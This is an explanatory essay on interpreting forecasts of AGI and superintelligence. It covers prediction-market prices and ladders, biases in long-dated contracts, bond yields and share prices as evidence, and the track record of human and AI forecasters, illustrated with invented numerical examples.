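The value of money and the cost of waiting can also combine. If the first trader, whose belief is 20% and whose w is 0.5, also has to wait four years without interest, she buys "yes" only below 9.5 cents and "no" only when "yes" costs more than 24 cents. Prices of 10 and 23 cents would then both be consistent with her belief.

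The size of the effect depends on the milestone. A company could announce AGI without changing consumer prices, so w is probably close to 1 for the announcement contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. The effect matters much more for a contract on superintelligence itself. *AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, uses a related idea to treat long-term interest rates as evidence on AI timelines. Metaculus forecasts and Manifold's play money avoid most of these distortions, but forecasters still have little reason to care about their scores in a world where no one survives to check them.

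### From a ladder of deadlines to a timeline

Contracts on the same milestone with different deadlines form a ladder, which a reader can turn into a timeline. In this invented example, it is January 2027, and the prices need no further correction.

| Deadline | Chance by then | Chance added since the previous deadline | Chance during the period if it hasn't happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 10% | 10 points | 10% |
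| January 2030 | 25% | 15 points | 17% |
| January 2032 | 40% | 15 points | 20% |
| January 2036 | 60% | 20 points | 33% |
| Later or never | – | 40 points | – |

Each figure in the third column is the difference between two neighbouring prices. A trader can bet that the milestone will arrive between the two deadlines by buying "yes" on the later contract and "no" on the earlier one. The pair pays two dollars if the milestone arrives in between and one dollar otherwise, so it costs one dollar plus the difference between the two prices, or $1.15 for 2028 and 2030.

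The lower quartile is January 2030, when the chance reaches 25%. The median is between January 2032 and January 2036. A straight line between those dates puts it at January 2034, but the contracts don't show whether the chance rises early or late in those four years. The upper quartile is after January 2036, if it exists. The contracts don't separate "later" from "never", so the chance may never reach 75%.

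The last column gives a better idea of whether traders expect the pace to change. The largest step in the table, 20 points between 2032 and 2036, covers a period twice as long as each of the two before it. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the start of each period, its chance per year is about 11% in 2030–2032 and about 10% in 2032–2036, so traders don't expect it to become much more likely in any one year after 2032.

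Some published medians, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, exclude the possibility that the milestone never arrives. If half of the last 40 percentage points represents "never", excluding that half here would move the median from January 2034 to January 2032.

Prices on a real ladder can be out of order, as they were on Kalshi when the contract for July 2028 cost less than the one for April. The chance that something happens by a deadline can't fall as the deadline moves later. If the two contracts have the same rules, a reader can replace both prices with a figure between them, giving more weight to the contract with more trading.

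Waiting for a payout distorts a ladder's prices more at later deadlines. Suppose everyone thinks the milestone is impossible, money earns 4% elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest. "Yes" prices of up to 3.8, 11.1, 17.8 and 29.7 cents can then persist for the four deadlines in the table. On a chart, those prices would form a steadily rising curve that looks just like a real forecast. So a smooth ladder isn't evidence that traders have thought carefully about the dates, and the prices for later deadlines need the most correction.

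### Why the gap between medians is not the median gap

Subtracting the median date for AGI from the median date for superintelligence can give an estimate of takeoff length that is wrong by years, even if both medians are correct. Three invented futures, each equally likely, show how this can happen.

| Future | AGI | Years until superintelligence | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 10 | 2038 |
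| B | 2030 | 1 | 2031 |
| C | 2035 | 1 | 2036 |
| Median | 2030 | 1 | 2036 |
| Average | 2031 | 4 | 2035 |

The medians for the two milestones are six years apart, even though takeoff lasts only one year in two of the three futures. This gap doesn't measure the length of takeoff because the medians come from different futures, with AGI in 2030 from future B and superintelligence in 2036 from future C.

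The gap between the medians can also understate takeoff time. If takeoff lasted five years in A, one in B and five in C, superintelligence would arrive in 2033, 2031 and 2040. The medians would be three years apart, but the median takeoff would be five years.

Averages don't have this problem. In the last row, the average takeoff of four years equals the difference between the two average dates. But if there is any chance that superintelligence never arrives, the average date has no finite value, which is one reason forecasters report medians.

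Adding a median gap to a median date, as with the Metaculus figures for weak AGI and superintelligence, has the same flaw as subtracting one median date from another, even if the same people answered both questions.

Two ladders do let us calculate the probability that the world will have AGI but not superintelligence on a given date. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving before 2030, superintelligence has a 25% chance, and superintelligence can't come first. Subtracting gives a 35% chance that the world has AGI but not superintelligence at the start of 2030. Subtracting the dates at which the two ladders reach the same probability, however, is not a sound way to estimate how long takeoff will last. That requires a question about the gap itself, such as whether superintelligence will arrive within two years of AGI.

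### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, while an ordinary contract pays out on what actually happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and the milestone has only a 5% chance of arriving in time if one happens, the overall chance is:

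0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5% = 36.5%

A reader can also work backwards from a market price, but the result depends on how likely she thinks a slowdown is. If the event still has a 5% chance with a slowdown, and she thinks a slowdown is 10% likely, a price of 36.5 cents implies a 40% chance of the event without one. If she thinks a slowdown is 50% likely, the same price implies a 68% chance.

Governments and companies are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing quickly, so the futures in which nobody slows it down are disproportionately ones in which it was advancing slowly anyway.

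Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. With no slowdown, the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving in time if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. If nobody could slow AI down, the overall chance would be 50%, as before. Now suppose the chance of a slowdown is 50% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, for an average of 30%. These assumptions give the following results.

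| Future | Chance of this future | Chance of the milestone in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, no slowdown | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Slow progress, no slowdown | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| Slowdown | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | – | 30.5% |

The overall chance is 30.5%, six percentage points lower than in the simple calculation, because a slowdown is most likely in the futures where the milestone was close.

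Among the futures without a slowdown, the milestone's chance is 29 out of 70, or about 41%. The same beliefs therefore give a 50% chance if nobody could slow AI down and a 41% chance if it turns out that nobody does, although both sound like forecasts that assume no slowdown. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters have estimated what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, which is closer to the first kind of forecast. So combining such an estimate with a separate probability of a slowdown will tend to overstate the overall chance.

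An exchange could measure the second meaning with two contracts. One would pay if the milestone arrived without a slowdown, and the other would pay if there was no slowdown, whether or not the milestone arrived. In the example they would cost 29 and 70 cents, and dividing the first price by the second gives 41%. That figure would still depend on the rules for what counts as a slowdown, and those rules would be hard to write.

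### How far a price should move a reader

A reader who already has a forecast can compare it with the market by working out what contract price it implies. Suppose she gives AGI a 30% chance by a certain date, and a contract pays $1 if a company announces AGI by then. She thinks the chance of an announcement is 60% if AGI exists and 10% if it doesn't. Her forecast for the contract is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, or 25%. If the contract trades at 25 cents, the price matches her forecast and gives her no reason to lower her 30%.

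If the price then rises to 40 cents, she still may not need to change her view of AGI, because the chance of a premature announcement could have risen from 10% to about 31% instead. She would have to look at what had happened, perhaps a chief executive's remark or a new model, to decide which explanation is likelier.

When a real disagreement remains, she can move her estimate part of the way towards the market price. Manski mentions that traders might take a weighted average of their own belief and the price. He shows that this wouldn't change the price in his model, so traders who copy the price don't add any information to it.

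The right weight depends on how wrong each forecast is likely to be. Suppose her estimate is 40%, with a typical error of 20 percentage points, and the market's corrected probability is 20%, with a typical error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, a standard statistical rule weights each forecast by one over the square of its typical error. The market then gets four times her weight, and she should move to 24%. If the market's typical error is instead 40 points, she gets four times the market's weight and should move only to 36%.

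Nobody knows how large the errors in superintelligence forecasts typically are, and a forecaster's errors are unlikely to be independent of the market's. If she and the traders formed their opinions by reading the same METR study, the price partly reflects what she already knows, and she should move her estimate less toward it. She should move it further if the traders may know something she doesn't, as employees of an AI company might. A thinly traded contract deserves little weight in either case.

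The more a reader trusts the market, the more the uncertainty in its price matters. For example, the four-year contract at 15 cents, without interest, is compatible with beliefs from 0.6% to 17.5%. A reader who believes 10% is within that range, so the price gives her no evidence against her estimate and she can keep it. A reader who believes 40% and gives the market a weight of one-fifth should move to between 32% and 35.5%. If she gives it a weight of four-fifths, her new estimate could be anywhere from 8.5% to 22%.

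## What do interest rates and share prices add?

Far more money is at stake in bond markets than in contracts on AGI. In July 2026, investors held $31.8 trillion of tradable US government debt (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). The price of a long-term bond depends on what investors expect over the next 10 to 30 years, so a widespread belief that superintelligence will transform the economy within that time should affect bond prices.

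The most useful bonds for this purpose are Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). Investors held $2.16 trillion of them. The government raises the amount it owes on TIPS in line with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate, the return above inflation.

Bond investors who predict superintelligence can also profit before it arrives. When yields rise, the prices of existing bonds fall, so someone who bets against long-term bonds gains as soon as other investors come to share the prediction and push yields up. The gains can be large. A 30-year bond that the Treasury sold in August 2020 at a yield of 1.4% was trading at about 48 cents on the dollar in July 2026, after 30-year yields had risen to about 5%.

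### Why growth and extinction should both raise rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to be dead have no reason to save. In both cases, fewer people want to lend, so interest rates have to rise to attract lenders.

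In the simplest model of this argument:

r = ρ + δ + γg

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting a year even if they will be no richer.
- δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction.
- γ (gamma) is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, being 1% richer makes another dollar worth about 1% less.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

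Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. The real interest rate is then 3% with 2% growth and 31% with 30% growth, the threshold Chow and his co-authors use for transformative AI. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add five percentage points to either rate.

The formula assumes that people know how fast consumption will grow. If they are unsure, they save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate. The formula also treats all growth alike, and Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise if AI keeps producing new goods that make extra money as valuable as before, or if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, but neither exception applies to extinction.

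### Why a small chance moves yields so little

Investors who give explosive growth a 10% chance price a bond by averaging its value in each possible future, not by taking a weighted average of the 31% and 3% interest rates. In a future where everyone is enormously rich or dead, the bond's payout is worth almost nothing, so a 10% chance of that future lowers the bond's price by about 10%. For a 30-year bond, that raises the yield by only about 0.35 percentage points.

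The table uses the same values as before. Growth stays at 2% for five years and then may jump to 30% for good.

| Chance of the jump | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| One-third | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| Certain | 17.0% | 26.3% |

We can therefore use yields to check whether investors are close to certain of explosive growth, but yields are a poor way to detect a 10% chance, because we would need to know what they would be without AI to within half a percentage point. The 30-year TIPS yield rose from −0.6% at the end of 2021 to 2.9% in July 2026, and Richter attributes the change to the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, their end, inflation and government debt.

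### Do real rates follow expected growth?

Chow and colleagues tested the growth half of their argument by comparing 10-year real yields in different countries with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. They took the real yields from inflation-linked bonds and subtracted an estimate of default risk. Across roughly 400 observations, real yields were about 0.6 points higher where forecasters expected one percentage point more growth. In a larger sample, they had to estimate real yields by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary yields, and the difference was only 0.19 points.

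They put more trust in changes over time, which gave estimates of γ between 0.2 and 1, averaging 0.53. If γ is about a half, 30% growth implies a real rate of roughly 16% instead of 31%. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates. The test also covers only ordinary growth, so extending it to 30% is a guess.

The evidence that people would invest less if they expected extinction is indirect. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment led people to save more because they expected to live longer. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but neither involved a risk shared by a whole economy.

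More modest expectations for AI could also raise interest rates. According to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026), the median US forecast of productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. The real interest rate implied by the forecasts rose from about 1.0% to 1.7%, an increase small enough to occur without anyone expecting superintelligence.

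### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; July 2026 version) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It found that long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The theory implies that yields should instead rise when AI turns out to be improving faster than investors thought.

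To see whether this was a coincidence, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates in place of the release dates. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, a change this large would occur within 15 trading days of a random date about 4% of the time, and within 30 trading days 13% of the time. A different test, which shifted the yields in time instead, gave 8% and 15%.

The pattern is stronger when the releases are split by how the median Metaculus date for general AI moved. It moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. With random dates, that would happen less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one.

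In the formula, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, the average release would have to cut expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It is hard to believe that better AI made investors so pessimistic, and Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations. One is that the gains from AI may go mostly to wealthy people who save them, and more saving pushes rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that falling yields needn't mean lower growth expectations, because faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US default.

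They also report that Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found the opposite pattern for models that anyone can download, with yields rising around their release. This difference would make sense if the effect depends on who captures the gains, but it also makes the effect's direction harder to predict.

Estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances, have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) looked for the cause in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" In three-day windows around AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. The test based on AI releases would miss beliefs that changed gradually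 or after something other than a release, such as METR's study.

### Yields in November and December 2026

METR published its study on 5 November. By 9 November, the 10-year real yield was 2.66%, almost the same as at an auction in September. It then rose quickly.

| Date in 2026 | 10-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 23 July (auction) | 2.44% |
| September (auction) | 2.65% |
| 9 November | 2.66% |
| 10 November | 2.78% |
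| 13 November | 2.91% |
| 19 November (auction) | 2.90% |
| 23 November | 2.78% |

The auction figures are from *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), an article on the German finance site AktienCheck, which reports that the yield was the highest at a 10-year TIPS auction since July 2002. The rise started on the day that the AI Futures Project published its new forecasts and Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But AktienCheck's *US-Anleihen* (2026) attributes the rise to the Federal Reserve. Traders were almost certain of an interest-rate increase in December and expected about four by September 2027. Inflation, at 3.8% in the year to October, is enough to explain those expectations without AI.

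Later in the month, investors apparently bought government bonds as a safe haven while shares and corporate debt were under pressure, according to *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026). *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that the ordinary 10-year yield, which includes expected inflation, was about 5.06% on 2 December, practically the same as at the November auction.

The 10-year real yield rose by about one percentage point over the year to 23 November, according to a later *US-Anleihen* article. If AI had caused the entire rise, the example in the earlier table would imply about a 13% chance of explosive growth starting in five years. Ordinary causes can explain the rise equally well, though investors may well see a chance of roughly that size. The yield's record high is 4.41%, set in January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom.

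Yields on bonds of different lengths give a rough idea of when investors expect rates to change. On 23 November, real yields on 5-, 10- and 30-year bonds were 2.58%, 2.78% and 3.19%. They imply a real rate of about 3.0% for years six to ten and 3.4% for the twenty years after that. If investors were sure that 30% growth would start in five years, the formula would put the rate for years six to ten near 31%.

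### Why share prices are harder to read

Chow and colleagues consider the share prices of AI companies a worse guide than interest rates. Shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone. Even if it didn't, a government might take over the most successful company, or the company might have promised to give away part of its profits. The company that succeeds first may also not be listed. Anthropic, for example, was still preparing to sell shares when METR's study came out, as KSL reported.

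Faster growth can lower share prices because it raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. If payouts to shareholders grow at the rate g forever and the interest rate is r, a share is worth one year's payout divided by r − g. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the share price is 100 times the payout whether growth is 2% or 30%. If γ is 2 instead, raising growth from 2% to 30% lowers the price from 33 times the payout to about 3 times.

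An AI company's profits could grow much faster than the economy, making its shares worth more, even without superintelligence. For example, if office demand for AI assistants raised a chip company's profits by 30% a year for ten years, those profits would end up almost 14 times as high, which would justify a very high share price today.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compares different kinds of assets. AGI should lower the value of companies it can replace and raise the value of assets that complement it. A widening gap between their values would be more informative than a high share price for one company, although ordinary automation would also widen the gap.

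In their event study, Andrews and Farboodi saw no clear response to model releases in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several leading AI companies use. The pressure on shares in late November 2026 is also weak evidence about METR's study, because yields had just risen and, as *US-Anleihen* points out, highly valued AI shares often fall when real yields rise.

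### Could investors be wrong?

In their original 2023 post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term real rates that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating it. The second is possible if few people with money expect transformative AI soon. Suppose the owners of 1% of all wealth give explosive growth a 50% chance and everyone else gives it none. The average probability, weighted by wealth, is then 0.5%. In the table's example, this would raise the 10-year yield by 0.04 percentage points, far too little to notice. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

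Believers could bet against the current price to correct it, but that is expensive. Someone who borrows a 30-year TIPS and sells it has to pay the lender the bond's return, which was about 3.3% above inflation on 19 November. The cash from the sale would earn only about 0.3% above inflation at the Federal Reserve's policy rate. The bet loses about 3% a year until other investors change their minds. If they change their minds only after growth has accelerated, a dollar of profit may be worth much less to believers.

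But the bet can still be worthwhile despite the cost of waiting. If the 30-year real yield rose by one percentage point within two years, the bond's price would fall by about 16%, while the bet would cost roughly 6%. A well-funded investor who expected others to take superintelligence seriously by 2028 would have good reason to bet. So if the bond market is mispriced, the shortage of believers explains it better than the cost of betting does.

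### A takeoff of months

The table gives a 10-year real yield of 7.7% if there is an even chance that explosive growth starts in five years. The actual yield is about 2.8%. If the theory is right that expecting explosive growth raises yields, this is strong evidence that the people who own most US government bonds don't expect a takeoff with that effect soon. But yields fell around model releases, which is some reason to doubt that part of the theory.

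However, bond investors care about growth and survival, not what an AI can do. Superintelligence could exist inside one company for years before it greatly raised consumption, and yields could stay low during that time.

Yields provide almost no evidence about whether takeoff would last months or years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in two years and that explosive growth starts as soon as superintelligence arrives. If takeoff lasts six months, the 10-year real yield in the example is 3.92%. If it lasts three years, the yield is 3.78%. The difference is 0.14 percentage points, and the actual yield moved by almost as much between 9 and 10 November.

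## How accurate are crowds and markets on questions like this?

Prediction markets are usually accurate in the last days before a contract settles and less accurate months ahead. A contract on superintelligence could run for years, and few contracts of that length have settled. The record of AI forecasts is also short and consists mostly of forecasts of benchmark scores, which forecasters have underestimated more often than overestimated.

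### Accuracy far from settlement

A market is well calibrated if its prices match how often events happen, so that about 20% of the contracts trading at 20 cents pay out. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, tested this on about 513,000 trades from the now-closed exchange Intrade. The trades came from 1,787 markets that ran for between about one month and 21 months.

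When a contract traded at 20 cents, the event happened 15.3% of the time, and at 80 cents, 87.4% of the time. Prices were therefore too close to 50 cents, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. The bias was stronger in political markets, where events priced at 20 cents happened only 10.9% of the time, and when settlement was more than 100 days away. Page and Clemen attribute it to the cost of tying up money.

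Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a similar pattern in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. He fitted this equation to different groups of trades:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). When a is 0, prices are perfectly calibrated if b is 1 and too close to 50 cents if b is above 1. On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before settlement and 1.32 more than a month before. The table gives b for trades more than a month before settlement, and the probability a 20-cent price would imply if a is 0.

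| Topic on Kalshi | b | Probability at a price of 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1.74 | 8% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 8% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 13% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.36 | 13% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 21% |

AI has no row in the table, and it is unclear which of the listed topics it most resembles. Le's model predicted b poorly for any topic he left out when fitting it, and he estimates that about half of the variation in b is noise. His longest time category also combines trades made five weeks before settlement with trades made a year or more before. If AI contracts behave like most others, a 20-cent price on a distant milestone is probably too high, but nobody knows by how much.

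### Markets, models and polls

Even an accurate market may add little to a simple calculation. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared markets with polls and statistical models on thousands of sporting events and films, and found that the markets had only a small advantage. According to Goel's summary of the same name on Messy Matters, the Las Vegas football market predicted final scores only 3% more accurately than a model with three parameters and 1% more accurately than a poll of football fans.

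The blogger Scott Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that these gains are less trivial than they sound. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games hard to predict, so no method can do very well. Adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points. The market did another 0.4 points better, half the gain from adding the records.

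Alexander thinks that, unlike the result of a football game, the answers to some questions about AI might be mostly predictable by someone who understood AI and economics well enough. If so, skill could matter more in forecasting superintelligence, but today's traders may not have that skill.

### The record on AI

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four of them were AI questions with surprising answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

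| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid progress in language models probably caused all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but the Olympiad result alone favours them by less than 4 to 1. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

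The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They greatly overestimated how cheap hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be by 2024 and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule. This somewhat supports the simple extrapolations that forecasters use for AI timelines. But the rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

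The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in its later expert panel. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. A reader noted in a comment on the institute's post that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

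People who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% reached). It was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% against 80.9%), and too low for computer use (60% against 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62% against 82%).

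Neither of Metaculus's main AGI questions has been settled, so the evidence on their accuracy is how much the forecasts have changed. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the medians on 31 October 2022 were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for general AI. Four years later, the weak AGI median had moved by about a year and the general AI median by almost ten. If the newer date for general AI is right, the older one was a decade too late. The XPT superforecasters' median for a similar system was 2060, so their error would be three times as large.

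### From benchmarks to superintelligence

So far, forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks hasn't shown who is right about the long run. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected them later.

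Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ by decades largely because Erdil considers benchmarks a poorer guide to general ability than Lifland does. Even in RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the tasks are much tidier than research inside an AI company, so a correct forecast of its scores is of little help in predicting when AI will automate that research.

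The 2025 forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2%, about three times the actual share.

Long-range forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the question. After the XPT, experts from all fields gave a 16% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 when the question called this "transformative AI". They gave a 10% chance of growth that fast by 2100 when the question didn't mention AI. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because it covers thirty more years and growth from any cause. Hadshar concludes that it is unclear how accurate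 forecasts over such long periods will be.

No crowd's median date for superintelligence has arrived yet. The next large set of XPT questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

Old market data suggest lowering a 20% price on a distant milestone, while the AI track record suggests raising forecasts of progress. These corrections don't simply cancel out, because one concerns how traders price unlikely events and the other concerns what forecasters believe about AI. A price could be higher than the probability traders believe, even if that probability is itself too low.

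### Thin trading and manipulation

An analysis in Asterisk found that heavier trading went with greater accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, but it found no significant relationship in shorter markets. Contracts on AGI are both long and thinly traded. Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19, which averaged only $8,000 each in trading volume, show what can go wrong when few people trade. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them gave a 3% chance that Germany would exceed 35,000 cases, which it did.

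Thin markets are also cheap to manipulate. Suppose everyone thinks an AGI announcement has a 12% chance, and a campaigner wants newspapers to report 40%. She buys 10,000 "yes" contracts at an average of 26 cents, which pushes the price to 40 cents. She pays $2,600 for contracts worth $1,200 on average, so she can expect to lose $1,400.

Other traders can profit by selling to her. If the contract settles in four years and pays no interest, selling at 40 cents gives an expected return of about 10% a year, which should attract other traders. But if she had pushed the price only to 20 cents, sellers would expect just 2.4% a year, less than they could earn elsewhere. A small distortion in the price of a long contract could therefore last for years.

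The evidence on manipulation of real markets is mixed. Page and Clemen cite several experiments in which prices resisted manipulation, and one study that reports successful attempts on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. They also cite a theory that manipulators make prices more accurate, because their losses attract better-informed traders. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) found a sustained and modestly successful attempt to manipulate Intrade's market on the 2012 US presidential election, which had far more traders than any contract on AGI.

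Traders can also manipulate how a contract is settled, rather than its price. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. A group holding "yes" waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office, then pressured the token holders who settle disputes to vote "yes". Scott Alexander knows of no other case in which the voting system really failed. The outcome of a contract on AGI would be easier to dispute, since people disagree about whether AGI already exists.

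### Knowledge inside the laboratories

Astral Codex Ten calls insider trading bad for traders but good for people who want information. Suppose OpenAI plans to announce AGI next week, and "yes" trades at 14 cents in a market on whether it will. An employee who knows about the plan buys until the price reaches 70 cents. The price is now a better forecast, but the people who sold to the employee will lose most of their stakes.

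Any accuracy gained from insider trading may not last. If ordinary traders expect to lose to insiders, they will offer worse prices or stop trading, and the market will be less accurate when no insider is active. A ban on insider trading protects ordinary traders but keeps some information out of the price.

Large trades aren't necessarily informed ones. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that prices were less accurate for large trades, with a b of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. He found no reliable difference on Polymarket. A sudden large purchase of an AGI contract could come from an employee, a manipulator or an enthusiast, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

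Employees also know more about the next few months than about superintelligence. They may have seen an unreleased model's scores or the date of an announcement. But Anthropic's staff disagreed even about how much of the company's recent acceleration came from AI, so they have no inside knowledge of whether the feedback loop will sustain itself.

An insider may be able to decide the outcome of a contract that depends on an announcement. An executive who holds "yes" shares could profit by using the word "AGI" in an interview. The price might then prove accurate, but only because the contract gave the executive a reason to say the word.

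### Forecasts with common sources

Averaging many forecasts works best when their errors are independent. Suppose each forecaster's typical error is 20 percentage points, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of c. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is then:

20 × √(c + (1 − c)/n)

| Correlation between errors | 1 forecaster | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
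| 0 | 20 points | 6.3 points | 2 points |
| 0.3 | 20 points | 12.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 0.6 | 20 points | 16 points | 15.5 points |

With a correlation of 0.6, ninety extra forecasters reduce the error by only half a point. Nobody has measured the correlation for superintelligence forecasts, but it is probably high because many people rely on METR's measurements and the AI Futures Project's forecasts, and some look at Metaculus before they trade.

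This also limits how much evidence agreement between platforms can add. If a Metaculus median and a Manifold price both shift toward earlier timelines in the week after a METR report, the two shifts are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals won by 1.25 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is like assigning the correct answer a probability of 50.6% instead of 50%. The lead was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points, which is like assigning 61% instead of 50%. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the spring 2026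 tournament.

An earlier comparison in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. In February 2026, the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake superforecasters on this test by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full report gives a very different picture from that summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

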